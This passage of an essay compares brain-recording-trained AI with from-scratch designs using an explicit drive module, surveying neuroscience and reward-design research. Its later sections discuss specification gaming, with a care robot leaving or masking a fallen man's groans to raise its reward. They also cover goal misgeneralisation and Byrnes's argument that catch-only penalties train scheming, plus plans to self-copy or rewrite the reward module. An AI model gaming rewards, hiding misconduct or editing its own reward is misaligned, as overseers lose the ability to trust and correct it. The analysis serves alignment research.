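In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) trained four language models to predict brain activity from text. They used scans of people who had read short scenarios about moral, immoral and neutral acts and rated how wrong each act was on a four-point scale. The team reduced each scan to 1,024 brain regions, and the models learned to predict activity in those regions from the scenarios. The team also trained the models on ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday moral questions, either alone or together with the brain data in different orders.

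If the scans contained something about moral judgement that the models lacked, training on them might have had two benefits. The models' internal activity should have become a better guide to new scans, and their answers to moral questions might have improved. The team measured the first with a "brain score", the usual correlation between predicted and actual activity. For the three models with published scores, it hardly moved:

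| Model | Brain score before training | Brain score after training on scans and ETHICS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.217 | 0.213 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.173 | 0.156 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 0.271 | 0.273 |

These changes are small compared with the scores' standard deviations of around 0.1. The models also didn't predict regions involved in moral reasoning any better than visual regions, which the team had included as a control. Adding scans didn't reliably improve the moral answers. RoBERTa-large averaged 80.6% with scans and 79.0% without, while DeBERTa-v2-xlarge averaged 52.9% with them and 64.1% without. Some of these averages come from only three or four training runs, and results varied a lot between runs.

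The failure could have several causes. The models were tiny by current standards, with at most 864 million parameters, and Mineault and colleagues suspect there was too little brain data. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that brain scans contain nothing useful about morality, but better evidence that extracting moral content from them isn't easy. Believers in value inheritance still have no positive result to cite.

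Brain-tuning has worked better for speech. Mineault and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers adjusted three families of speech models, Wav2vec2.0, HuBERT and Whisper, using fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. Afterwards, the models' internal activity more closely matched activity in brain regions that process meaning, and the models relied less on low-level features of the sound. They also got better at recognising speech and at predicting the type of sentence in a recording. According to Donoso, researchers have seen similar improvements with recordings from as few as six or eight people.

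Brain recordings can therefore change how a model represents the world, sometimes for the better. The experiment improved the models' understanding of speech, but it gave them no goals or choices that could have revealed a change in values. As of 2024, Mineault and colleagues had not yet seen anyone use brain data to improve a model in a way that clearly mattered for safety.

### Copying how a brain sees

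The best-documented safety benefit of brain data is in vision. Image-recognition networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are tiny, deliberate changes to a picture that people would hardly notice but that make a network misread it. Several teams have trained networks to classify images while making them resemble the visual cortex of a mouse or monkey in some way.

Mineault and colleagues collected four such studies. One used responses from about 8,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex, and the network's accuracy on noisy greyscale pictures rose by 22.5%. Another used responses from 188 monkey neurons, and accuracy under attack rose by about 10% to 21%. The largest gains, of up to 37%, came from a network whose first stage imitated the early visual cortex of monkeys. However, most of these comparisons were with ordinary networks, not with networks already hardened against attack.

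To find out why the method works, Mineault and colleagues ran a simulation in which a small network stood in for the brain. They trained this network to resist attacks, then used it as a teacher for student networks. Students that learned only from the teacher's answers classified 45% of attacked examples correctly when training data were scarcest, while students that also learned to match the teacher's internal activity got 62%. But training a student directly on attacked examples worked better, at 68%, and combining the two methods added at most about one percentage point. In a harder image task, the benefit of matching the teacher shrank and finally disappeared as the researchers added noise to the teacher's activity, and real brain recordings are very noisy.

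The rise from 45% to 62% is the interesting result for value inheritance, because those students became harder to fool with altered examples even though they had matched the teacher's activity only on ordinary ones. Copying a system's internal activity can therefore transfer a useful property that copying its answers transfers less well, and a defender of the hybrid could hope that human values would transfer in the same way.

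The analogy is loose, though. The students had the same task as the teacher and access to clean measurements of its activity. They learned to classify more reliably, but a network that is very hard to fool about what is in a picture could have any goals. A household robot with better vision might be less likely to mistake a sleeping cat for a cushion, but the better vision would not make it any more motivated to avoid hurting the cat.

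### From predicting a value to acting on it

A system can predict what people value without sharing their values, as a good con artist does. Training a model on brain recordings does not push it toward sharing them, because the loss function rewards only accuracy. The model gets the same credit for correctly predicting the brain activity of someone horrified by a cruel act as for correctly predicting that of someone delighted by a kind one.

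A defender could reply that caring doesn't have to be a separate component. When an honest woman finds a wallet, activity in her cortex leads from seeing it, through thoughts about the owner, to the movements of handing it in. A sufficiently complete model would predict that whole sequence. If engineers connected its predictions to a robot's arms, the robot would hand in the wallet too, and for practical purposes it would be as honest as she is.

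This reply is reasonable for a model that reproduces the causes of a person's choices, but for a looser imitation it is reasonable only in situations like those in the training data. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a fairly accurate imitation of people is much easier to get than a mechanism that generalises as people do. It predicts that researchers will use machine learning to fill in whatever they cannot copy from the brain, and argues that each patch weakens the reason to expect human values from the result. Machine learning supplies nearly all of the mechanism in a recording-trained model.

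Even people can know what is right without being moved by it. Researchers tested patients with prefrontal damage, some injured early in life and others as adults, on a card game in which some decks paid large immediate rewards but lost money in the long run. Healthy players gradually came to avoid the bad decks and began to sweat slightly when they considered a risky card. The patients kept choosing the bad decks and did not develop this warning response, although a sudden loud noise made them sweat normally. Many patients injured as adults can describe sensible solutions to social problems in a laboratory but fail to act on them in daily life.

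The orbitofrontal cortex, which today's human models predict poorly, is close to the damaged region in many of these patients. Like the patients, a hybrid built from such models might express fluent opinions about right and wrong that have little influence on its choices. This is speculation, but it is a reason to test what a hybrid does as well as what it says.

Engineers could try to make the system pursue whatever the model predicts people would value. But a system that searches through many plans will tend to find ones the model scores too highly. Suppose the model scores 1,000 plans. It scores 999 ordinary ones correctly, and the best of them gets a 10. People would hate the remaining plan, but it is unlike anything the model has seen, and the model wrongly gives it a 12. A planner that picks the highest score will choose that plan, even though the model is right about 99.9% of them.

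### Putting brain signals into the reward

Donoso's *reinforcement learning from human brain* is a more developed proposal for connecting human valuation to a model's behaviour. It builds on the reward models that developers already use to train language models. Donoso would record people's brain activity as they rated answers, and add a signal from it to the reward. For a request x and an answer y, the training would aim to raise the average value of:

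r(x, y) + α B(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's estimate of the rating, and B is a number derived from brain activity linked to valuation. The last term penalises the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself, by comparing the probability π that the model now gives to the answer with the probability π₀ that it gave before. The weight α sets the strength of the brain signal, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

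Suppose a man asks for comments on his business plan. An honest answer has an estimated rating of 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, but the flattering answer produces a stronger brain response, 0.8 against 0.2. Ignoring the penalty, the honest answer scores higher when α = 0.2, by 1.04 to 0.96, and the flattering answer scores higher when α = 0.5, by 1.2 to 1.1. The flattering answer scores higher whenever α is above one third.

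Whether the brain signal improves the training depends on what it measures. It might reveal doubts that raters were too rushed or polite to express, or a pleasure they had sensibly decided to ignore. Donoso sees an advantage in some of these signals being automatic, because that makes them more immediate and objective than deliberate ratings. But people's considered values often involve overruling an automatic reaction, and Donoso also cites evidence that self-control changes value signals in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

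Companies already pay people to rate answers. Donoso has not yet tested the proposal, but expects that adding EEG, which measures electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, would raise the cost only slightly. Researchers have already used EEG signals to guide robots, and a recent study used them to match generated images to people's preferences. A scanner would measure the valuation regions more fully, but it would cost more, and raters would have to lie still inside it. A model in training also produces far more answers than people could judge in a scanner, so developers would have to predict most of the brain signals with another network, and the model could learn to exploit that network's mistakes.

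If Donoso's proposal works, it will help get a system to act on human valuations, because training would reward the system for doing so. But the help comes through the reward function, so a team with an empty artificial cortex could add the same term to its own reward, though it would then need brain recordings. The proposal is therefore a reason to measure people's brains, but not especially to copy their cortex.

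A reader who reviewed Byrnes's essay on connectomics suggested that an AI might study an emulation to infer what humans value, without anyone using the emulation as an agent. A model trained on brain recordings could perhaps serve the same purpose, though more crudely. The model would not need to care about anything, but the AI consulting it would still need a reason to respect the values it inferred.

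### Inheriting the bad with the good

Inheriting human values perfectly would also bring problems. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that humans wage war, favour their own families and political allies, and are easy to manipulate. They add that even a copy of an admirable person, such as Gandhi, could behave in unintended ways because of small copying errors or different experiences, much as identical twins can lead very different lives.

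Their answer is to copy selectively, reproducing the robustness of human perception and the capacities for cooperation and for understanding other minds, while trying to leave out the known flaws. This is a sensible research strategy, but it gives up much of the appeal of value inheritance, which was that engineers would get human values without having to understand them. To keep a parent's protectiveness but remove the readiness to hurt outsiders, engineers would have to find both in the network and separate them, and the two may not be separate.

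Ordinary human values may also be less safe in a machine than in a person. Most people's ambitions do limited damage partly because other people are about as strong and clever, and can resist or punish them. A system that thinks faster than its overseers and can run as many copies would be harder to resist or punish. A mild wish for status that is merely annoying in a person could become dangerous in such a system.

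The reply about relative safety still partly holds here. A hybrid with the usual human mixture of kindness and selfishness might well be preferable to a machine with goals that no human would recognise, if that were the realistic alternative. But the from-scratch design need not have alien goals if its builders can write a good reward function. The comparison depends on how likely they are to succeed and how much of the human mixture a hybrid would inherit.

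### What recordings could add to text

People have written a great deal about what they value, in laws, novels, advice columns and arguments, and either design could learn from it. Karpov and colleagues' best result on the standard test of everyday moral judgement, 92.3%, came from a model they had adjusted using only the written questions. Recordings are worth their cost only if they add something that people's words and choices don't already provide.

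Mineault and colleagues see two situations in which brain recordings might help. One is where a recording yields more information for the money than behaviour does. That is hard to achieve, since speech conveys about 39 bits a second and, by one estimate, many other kinds of behaviour convey at most about 10. In the studies they surveyed, the best decoding rates were about 7 bits a second from fMRI and about 13 from electrodes in or on the brain. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but text is far cheaper to collect than brain scans.

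In the other situation, behaviour doesn't reveal the information at all. Two raters may click on the same answer, one with complete confidence and the other after a struggle. Donoso suggests that brain signals could distinguish them, so that training would give more weight to the confident rating. Recordings might also pick up social intuitions that people cannot explain, or the difference between real agreement and politeness. Researchers can get some of this information more easily by asking raters how sure they are or timing their answers. But people can't report feelings they haven't noticed, and they may not admit to motives that embarrass them.

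Unfiltered reactions are not obviously a better guide to human values than considered words. A man who feels a flash of contempt for a beggar, is ashamed of it and gives him some money reveals something about his values at each step. A brain scanner might pick up the contempt most clearly, while the man would probably write more about the shame in a diary. A system trained on both sources might understand him better than one trained on either alone. To show that adding brain recordings makes a system more trustworthy, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical systems, one with the recordings and one without, and compare what they do when the decent choice requires a sacrifice.

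## How would the missing drives be specified and connected?

A recorded cortex may not include human motives, so the hybrid's drive module has to supply most of them. Engineers would have to decide what the module computes and how it exchanges signals with the cortex.

### What the module computes

A drive module would track internal variables such as energy, temperature or recent social contact. It would compare each with a set point, the level that counts as normal, and calculate rewards from the differences. It would also contain reflexes that act before the cortex responds, such as jerking a robot's hand back from a hot pan.

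Even a simple drive has several effects. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025), part of Byrnes's series on brain-like AGI, describes a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that responds when an animal is undernourished. These neurons produce the sensation of hunger and start rewarding the cortex for getting food. They also reduce fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. An engineer who specified only the reward for food would leave out most of the drive's effects.

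Some of the module's signals would have to change how the cortex works, as neuromodulators do in the brain. Some would change gain, which is how strongly a unit responds to a given input. In the earlier food example, hunger would have to multiply a cortical unit's gain by five. Others would change the learning rate, which is how much each error changes what the system has learned. Young songbirds do something like this, according to Asterisk. While a bird practises alone, dopamine neurons signal whether each note came out closer to its tutor's song or further away. When it sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, so the song stays the same.

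### Reward as a return to balance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give a formula for rewards of this kind. Homeostasis is the body's regulation of quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. The two researchers describe the state of the body as a list of numbers, h₁, h₂ and so on, each with its own set point h*. The drive D is the overall distance from the set points:

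D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m control how the separate distances combine. The reward for an event is the fall in drive that it causes:

r = D(before) − D(after)

With one variable and both exponents equal to 1, D is the gap between the current level and the set point. Suppose a robot has a variable for companionship with a set point of 10, and a chat with a friend raises the level by 3 units.

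| Level before the chat | Level after | Gap before | Gap after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| 8 | 11 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| 9 | 12 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The same chat is rewarding when the robot is lonely and punishing when it has had nearly enough company, so the engineers don't need separate rules for loneliness and for wanting to be left alone.

Keramati and Gutkin make n larger than m, and both larger than 1, to match animal behaviour better. With n = 4 and m = 2, the reward for the chat is 27 at level 4 but only 9 at level 7, so a lonelier robot receives a larger reward. Other unmet needs reduce the reward. If the robot at level 7 is also 6 units short of energy, the reward for the chat falls from 9 to about 1.1. Hunger similarly reduces sexual behaviour in animals.

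Keramati and Gutkin also proved that if a learner discounts future rewards, maximising this reward is equivalent to minimising its discounted distance from the set points over time. Without discounting, only the first and last states matter, so a robot that spent a year lonely and then recovered would score the same as one that had company throughout. Later work has used the same approach in artificial agents. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, for example, applies it to feeding.

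Set points appeal to anyone worried about trust, because a robot that has had enough company gains nothing from getting more. But it may still gain from controlling its access to company. Animals learn to act before a need arises. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, animals received a cue before daily alcohol injections, which lowered their body temperature. Over eight days they learned to counteract the drop, and when the cue came without the alcohol, their temperature rose above normal. A robot that could plan further ahead might stop its friends from leaving to avoid becoming lonely later.

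The module must also estimate how much each event changes each variable, and the estimate can be wrong. According to Keramati and Gutkin, animals judge food and drink by taste and smell, long before digestion. They like saccharin, although it has no calories. In another experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth but not one that delivered it to the stomach, though both would have relieved their thirst equally well. A module that rewards company would likewise need a measurable sign that company is present, and the robot might learn to pursue the sign instead of the company.

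### Loneliness and anger in mice

Mice have a circuit for social need that looks much like the robot's. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult female siblings for up to five days and then measured how much they interacted when reunited. Longer isolation led to more interaction, and an hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days.

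The team found two groups of neurons in the hypothalamus that appear to control this. One group is active while a mouse is alone and inactive when it has company. When the researchers used light to activate these neurons in mice that already lived in groups, the mice sought more contact. They also avoided a chamber where they received the stimulation, which suggests that the stimulation felt unpleasant. The other group becomes active when the mouse is reunited with others, and it inhibits the first. Mice preferred a chamber where the researchers stimulated this second group, which also connects to the brain's dopamine system.

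Like hunger, this drive has several separate outputs. When Liu and colleagues stimulated the loneliness neurons' connections to one region, the mice avoided the place where it happened but ate and socialised as usual. Stimulating the connections to another region made the mice eat less, but they showed no sign of disliking the stimulation.

The circuit only partly matches the set-point formula. Social need grows with isolation and shrinks with company, as the formula predicts. But the experiments give little support to the idea that too much company is punishing, because switching on the satiety neurons in mice that lived in groups did not change how much they interacted.

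The circuit also responds to touch specifically, rather than to company in general. Mice that could hear and smell their siblings through a perforated divider still showed about as much need for contact as mice housed alone. In one strain, isolated mice sought less contact after running 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth. Running through the cloth tunnel inhibited more than 90% of the loneliness neurons. Just as saccharin tastes sweet without providing sugar, the cloth provides soft touch without company, so a robot with a faithful copy of this circuit could partly satisfy its need for company with a piece of fabric.

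Aggression shows that a drive module would need a memory. Stimulating certain neurons in another part of the hypothalamus makes male mice attack their cagemates. The Transmitter's *Cracking the neural code for emotional states* describes recordings by David Anderson's group at Caltech that suggest these neurons vary by degree, rather than acting as a switch as researchers used to think. Their combined activity can settle at any of a continuous range of levels, a pattern called a line attractor. The level rises as the mouse becomes more aggressive and stays up for a while after the intruder has gone.

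Engineers could imitate this with a variable that keeps 99% of its value at each time step and adds any new provocation. After 100 steps without provocation, it would still be at 37% of its starting level.

Copying the way aggression interacts with other drives would be harder. In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, an unrelated need such as hunger can only reduce the reward from something else. But hungry mice become more aggressive until they are close to starving, and then less aggressive. Aggression also depends on the hormones oxytocin and vasopressin. When researchers stopped the neurons from detecting them, the line attractor did not form and the mice were less aggressive. Anderson's group does not yet know which neurons respond to the attractor's level or how they use it. Nobody knows whether human anger works the same way.

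### How a fixed module could recognise a friend

The mouse's loneliness circuit can rely on touch, which reaches the brain by much the same route in every mouse. But many human drives respond to things that only a trained cortex can recognise. Byrnes gives the example of hearing an acquaintance say something about politics that implies you are stupid. To feel hurt, you need concepts of this person, politics and what people imply. In his view, these concepts form during life, in places that the genome can't specify in advance. So the genome can't simply connect the neurons for "insult" or "friend" to the right drive.

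This is a version of the symbol grounding problem. Even if the brain learns the connection, something has to provide the correct answers that its learning rule needs.

Byrnes's proposed solution is the thought assessor. Each assessor receives activity from the learning subsystem and predicts one particular signal in the steering subsystem, such as fear. He illustrates the process with a young child who meets a strange man:

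1. A crude innate detector in the brainstem registers an adult. It cannot tell strangers from family, and its signal causes fear unless the assessors predict safety. They predict nothing yet about this man, so the child becomes afraid.
2. The assessor for fear had not predicted this. It adjusts its connections so that the cortical activity representing this man will predict fear next time.
3. The man stays, plays with the child and does no harm. The fear fades, and the assessors learn to predict calm and play instead.
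4. On a later visit, the detector still registers an adult. But the assessors now predict safety, the brainstem circuit accepts their prediction, and the child is relaxed.

An innate circuit now responds to this man as it would to a friend, although it represents neither him nor friendship. It only receives a signal on a line that always means "safe."

In a simple mathematical version, an assessor's prediction p is a weighted sum of the activities xᵢ of many cortical units. When the true signal s arrives, the assessor changes each weight by

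η (s − p) xᵢ

where η is the learning rate. Suppose a unit for "Anna" is active whenever Anna visits, and each visit produces a comfort signal of 1. If η is 0.5 and no other unit contributes, the weight rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. Soon the mere thought of Anna is enough to predict comfort, and the steering subsystem can reward a plan to see her. A unit for "rain" that is active on good and bad days alike would gain weight on some days and lose it on others.

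The assessors can also learn the wrong thing. Goslings learn to follow whatever suitable object they see between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, which is nearly always their mother but can be a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that a crude visual detector trains a "mother" assessor during those hours, and that the assessor then stops learning. He offers this as a plausible sketch and does not claim to know the research on imprinting well. If he is right, a good connection depends on both a good detector and a suitable upbringing.

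Byrnes thinks the brain may have hundreds or thousands of assessors. The Asterisk essay cites suggestive evidence from fruit flies, which have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, but it warns that the theory's biology and algorithms are incomplete. Byrnes's latest account, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), is still a sketch of how social drives such as compassion and spite might connect to learned concepts. Engineers only need assessors to work in a machine, whether or not the theory is true of brains.

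### When the cortex comes from recordings

A model trained only on recordings of the cortex would not include thought assessors, which Byrnes expects to find mainly in the extended striatum, beneath the cortex. TRIBE v2 covers parts of the striatum but predicts deep regions poorly. A hybrid's builders would therefore have to add the assessors themselves.

Engineers of a hybrid would have one advantage: a network trained on cortical recordings might already contain something like the concept of a friend. They could show the network thousands of labeled scenes with friends and strangers, and train an assessor to distinguish the two using the network's internal activity. They could then test the assessor on new scenes before the system acted on its own. In a from-scratch design with drives switched on from the start, the assessors would have to learn while the concepts were still forming, as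 they do in a gosling.

This advantage may not be large, because a from-scratch team could also let its network learn about people from ordinary video first, then train the assessors on the same labelled scenes. The hybrid would keep an advantage only if its concepts were easier to find or closer to human ones.

Finding the right concept would be difficult in either case. If most of the friends in the labelled scenes are smiling, the assessor may learn to detect smiles, and a smiling swindler would then trigger it. A drive for company would also need the concept of a friend of one's own. Someone who watches *Friends* in a scanner sees that Joey and Chandler like each other, but neither of them is the viewer's friend. A network trained on such recordings could therefore have a good concept of friendship between other people but little that represents a friend of its own.

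The hybrid is also at a disadvantage when it comes to sending signals from the drive module to the cortex. As the hunger example showed, a network cannot learn what a drive does if the recordings don't show when the drive was active. There is also probably no single place to connect the module. *Human thirst behavior requires transformation of sensory inputs by intrinsic brain networks* used fMRI to study how the need for water leads to an intention to drink. In its model, a small nucleus detects the need, which then affects the intention through three large networks in turn. The analysis relies on statistical relationships in brain scans, so it is only moderate evidence about causes. But if the model is roughly right, engineers would have to reproduce effects across much of the cortex to make a hybrid thirsty in a human way.

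A from-scratch network could receive its drive signals from the start of training and learn to use them along with everything else. The hybrid's builders could get a similar result by continuing to train their network with the module connected, but this would change the cortex they had copied. Otherwise they would need many more scans of people in known states. A recorded cortex probably makes it a little easier for the module to recognise what matters, but considerably harder for it to influence what the cortex does.

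### A designed drive for a simulated fish

The best evidence that engineers can write a drive with realistic effects comes from zebrafish larvae, which are much simpler animals than humans. *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents* (Keller, Tornell and colleagues, 2025) studies what the larvae do when swimming gets them nowhere. If researchers hold a larva's head still and show it moving stripes that don't respond to its efforts, it struggles for a while, gives up, and later tries again. Earlier experiments showed that certain neurons signal each failure, and that support cells called astrocytes add up these signals and eventually suppress swimming.

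Keller and colleagues built a virtual fish with a jointed body, simple vision and a neural network for a brain. It first learned to swim in a normal environment and formed a model of how its movements changed what it saw. The researchers froze this model as a memory of how swimming ought to work. They then held the virtual fish's head still, and it began to learn a second model of its new situation. Their drive, called 3M-Progress, compares the two:

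reward = |ε̂ − ε|

Here ε is the current mismatch between the predictions of the two models, and ε̂ is a running average of recent mismatches. The fish gets a reward when the mismatch moves away from its recent average in either direction, so it gets little reward for struggling or resting indefinitely. A small penalty for effort also encourages it to try resting.

After about 10 million training steps, the virtual fish switched between effort and passivity much as real larvae do. Versions with four established curiosity drives ended up either always active or always passive. The team then compared the network's internal activity with recordings of about 130,000 neurons and 130,000 astrocytes in real larvae, matching each cell to the most similar artificial unit. The 3M-Progress fish accounted for nearly all the variation that was consistent between animals. The other drives, including a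 simple one based on saving energy, accounted for less.

The result is impressive, but it covers only one behaviour, and the researchers designed the drive with that behaviour in mind. In the first environment, they also shaped the reward so that the fish would rest once it had regained its position. The comparison with real brains used average activity around the moments when the fish switched between swimming and resting. Activity in many cells probably rises or falls in similar ways then, so matching it is easier than matching everything a brain does.

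The virtual fish learned without any brain recordings. The team used recordings only to test it. In that respect it is a small from-scratch design, and its success suggests that the right drive can push an untrained network towards brain-like activity. It is weaker evidence on whether engineers could attach a drive to a network that had learned from recordings.

### How much is still missing

A human drive module would have to cover far more than giving up when swimming fails. Chen and Macosko list aversions ranging from itch, nausea and bitter tastes to loneliness and embarrassment, and they also count compassion and curiosity as innate drives. In rodents, researchers have produced thirst, itch and nausea by stimulating particular groups of cells. In a few human patients, electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has brought on despair, shame or extreme generosity. These cases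 suggest that people have circuits for such states, but they don't show what activates those circuits in ordinary life, which an engineer would need to know.

Chen and Macosko call the steering subsystem the brain's "dark matter" because it is vast and mostly unmapped. Its circuits are so specialised that neuroscientists would learn little about embarrassment even from a full account of swallowing.

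To speed up the work, Marblestone and Payne propose in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that the United States government spend $150 million over five years on complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, of five small mammals' brains. About a third would buy equipment, and the rest would pay for running it. No mammal's full reward circuitry has yet been mapped. They estimate that new microscopes and software could soon cut the cost of a mouse connectome from about a billion dollars to closer to $30 million.

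They chose the animals for their contrasting social lives. The five brains would come from a male and a female laboratory mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form monogamous pairs, tree shrews defend territories, and naked mole-rats live in highly cooperative colonies. If a circuit appears in the vole but not the mouse, it might help explain lasting attachment. They plan to finish mapping the male mouse's brain by the end of the second year, label its reward circuits in the third, and add the other three species in the fourth. Both authors work on this kind of technology and have an interest in its funding, though the maps would be free to use.

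The maps would be useful to both designs, but nobody could translate them directly into a drive module. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but the mouse aggression circuit also depends on hormones and on activity that lasts for minutes. Researchers would still need experiments like those of Liu and colleagues to find out what each circuit responds to and does. None of the five brains is human, and some of the drives that matter most for trust may have changed a lot since the human and mouse lineages split.

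Engineers who built either design before this work was finished would probably write a short module with the few drives they understood. Chen and Macosko think evolution kept animals in check with many opposing drives, so leaving most of them out could leave the remaining drives unchecked as well as make the system less human. For example, a robot might strongly want company but have nothing like pity or embarrassment to limit what it would do to get it.

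## Does an explicit drive module make a system auditable?

A written drive module is attractive partly because outsiders could check it. A hybrid would calculate its rewards in a separate piece of code that an inspector could read in full. Language models have nothing comparable. If a model tends to flatter its users, that tendency is spread across billions of weights, and researchers have to infer it from the model's answers or from patterns in its internal activity.

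Nobody seems to have published auditability as an argument for hybrids, but Byrnes supplies the best premise for it in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025). The reward function is a tiny part of a program but has an enormous influence on what the program ends up doing, so it ought to be worth checking. For example, if someone swapped AlphaZero's rewards for winning and losing, the same program would become superhumanly good at losing.

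A written module would also allow routine engineering checks. Engineers could feed it recorded scenes, check that it produced the expected rewards, and repeat the test after every edit. They could also log each reward with the drive that produced it. If a care robot began following an old woman from room to room, investigators could check the log to see whether its drive for company had been rewarding this. Engineers could then switch off that drive and leave the others running. A regulator could compare the module line by line with last month's version.

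### Three different audits

An explicit drive module makes the reward rule easy for an inspector to check, but not the value function that the system has learned from it or a particular plan that the system is about to carry out.

Experience shapes the value function, so two robots with identical modules would value different things if one were trained in a hospital and the other in a hotel. The module's code would not reveal the difference. Byrnes gives a human example in *Reward function design: a starter pack* (2025). Many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts. Their reward function would score the drug as good, but their value function scores it as bad, and their choice follows the value function. Some people with an addiction take medication that stops the drug from being rewarding, which amounts to editing their own reward function. This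 is sensible for them, but a robot that did the same to its drive module would alarm an engineer.

Plans are harder still to check, because the system judges a plan with its value function before acting, and the module calculates the reward only afterwards. A late correction does no harm if the system plans to try a new way of folding towels, but it comes too late if the system plans to copy itself onto outside computers or rewrite the module. To stop such a plan, an inspector would need to know what outcome the system expected and which part of that outcome made the plan attractive, and the module contains neither piece of information.

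### A rule about distress

Suppose engineers want a care robot to be kind, and they write the rule "reward a fall in the predicted distress of a nearby person". A detector uses cameras and microphones to estimate distress from 0 to 10, and gives 0 when nobody is nearby. An old man falls in the kitchen and cannot get up. His distress is 8, and the detector gets this right. The robot has several options:

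| What the robot does | The man's distress afterwards | Detector's reading afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps him up | 2 | 2 | +6 |
| Walks into the next room | 8 | 0 | +8 |
| Turns up the radio until it drowns out his groans | 8 | 1 | +7 |

Helping earns the smallest reward. A careful reader of the code would probably notice the problem with leaving, because the detector returns 0 for an empty room. The engineers could fix it by ignoring any change when a person goes out of range. The reader might also ask what happens when distress rises. If the rule rewards falls in distress but ignores rises, the robot can repeatedly frighten the man, comfort him and collect a reward. Penalising rises at the same rate removes the net gain, since the 5 points lost for frightening him cancel the 5 gained for soothing him.

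The radio is a harder problem because the fault is in the detector, which would almost certainly be a trained network. Testers could try loud music, dim light and blankets over faces, but they would have to think of each trick in advance. A good planner searches for high-scoring actions, including ones the testers missed.

Even if the engineers fixed all of this, they would still have to find out what the robot had learned to value. It may turn on the radio because it has learned that the man likes music, or because it has learned that music hides his groans. If his distress falls and the detector measures it correctly, the module's log will contain the same entry in both cases.

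### When the rule is right but the learned goal is wrong

The trick with the radio is an example of specification gaming, in which a system earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct in every training case, but the system learns a different goal that coincides with the intended one in those cases.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes two well-known examples of systems learning something other than what was intended. A game-playing program rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead. A network meant to recognise pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognise which hospital had taken them.

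The care robot could make the same kind of mistake. If every distressed person in its training had fallen over, it might learn to value getting people upright. It would get the maximum reward in training, then pull a woman with a broken back to her feet. Neither the rule nor the reward log would show the error. To find it, testers would need a scene in which standing up makes things worse, so they would have to suspect this mistake before they could test for it.

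The usual remedy is to train on more varied cases, so that fewer wrong goals lead to a perfect score. That should help with broken backs, but it would not remove a goal such as "do whatever earns reward", because a system with that goal could score perfectly on any set of training cases.

### Punishing only what people catch

Byrnes makes a more pessimistic argument in *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the system's visible behavior and the state of the outside world. A penalty for lying is one example. It applies only when somebody detects the lie, so in practice it penalizes getting caught.

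Suppose a robot tells 100 lies during training. People catch 95 of them, and the robot loses 10 points for each. The other five succeed and earn 1 point each. The average score for a lie is −9.45, so a learner that put all lies in one category would learn to avoid lying. A learner that could tell the cases apart would do better to assign −10 to lies that people can check and +1 to lies that they can't.

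Byrnes argues against relying on the system to settle on the simpler lesson, because learning algorithms already cope with exceptions like this one, such as the Pac-Man ghosts that are dangerous except when they turn blue. Developers could also set traps, tempting the system with fake opportunities to misbehave and punishing it when it takes them. Byrnes recommends traps as a check on a system but doesn't expect them to give it good motives. He compares the method to punishing a prisoner for several failed escapes. The prisoner learns which escapes fail, but will still leave if a riot kills the guards and the front door is open.

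Byrnes concludes that such reward functions will inevitably produce scheming, where a system acts cooperative while looking for a chance to do serious harm. He acknowledges that his basic argument isn't conclusive, since reinforcement learning often fails to find the highest-scoring strategy. A commenter on the essay objected that training rewards only results achieved within a limited period, so a slow grab for power would go unrewarded, and that Byrnes should claim only that scheming might happen. Byrnes answered that people plan far beyond anything they have received rewards for, and gave the example of his ten-year-old, who has a 30-year career plan.

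That reply shows that a brain-like system could make long plans, but not that the plans would be sinister. The argument is a good reason not to rely on clean test results, and a weaker reason to treat scheming as inevitable. It is also a problem for the drive module, because the drives that are easiest to write down and check depend on sensors, such as microphones and battery gauges, and if Byrnes is right, modules built from those drives would be among the least safe.

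### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes thinks human social drives work differently, because they respond to what a person is thinking as well as to what is in front of them. A woman who sees a large spider stays uneasy even if she closes her eyes, because her brain also responds to her belief that the spider is there. In the same way, people can feel bad about a friend who is suffering in another country.

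This kind of reward would deal with one of the care robot's bad options, walking into the next room. If the distress signal came from the robot's own model of the world, leaving would bring no reward while the robot still believed that the man was on the floor. Byrnes thinks the brain uses a further safeguard, in which the predictor that recognises other people learns only when real people are present and keeps working without learning when they are absent. Otherwise people would gradually discover that hurting absent friends brings no direct punishment, and their compassion for those friends would fade.

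The drawback is that much of the rule would move out of the readable code. The distress signal would come from a thought assessor, which might draw on a huge number of cortical units. A line in the module might then be "reward a fall in the output of assessor 212", which an inspector could read easily but learn very little from. The inspector could log the output, which would always stand for predicted distress, but could not easily tell which thoughts had produced it.

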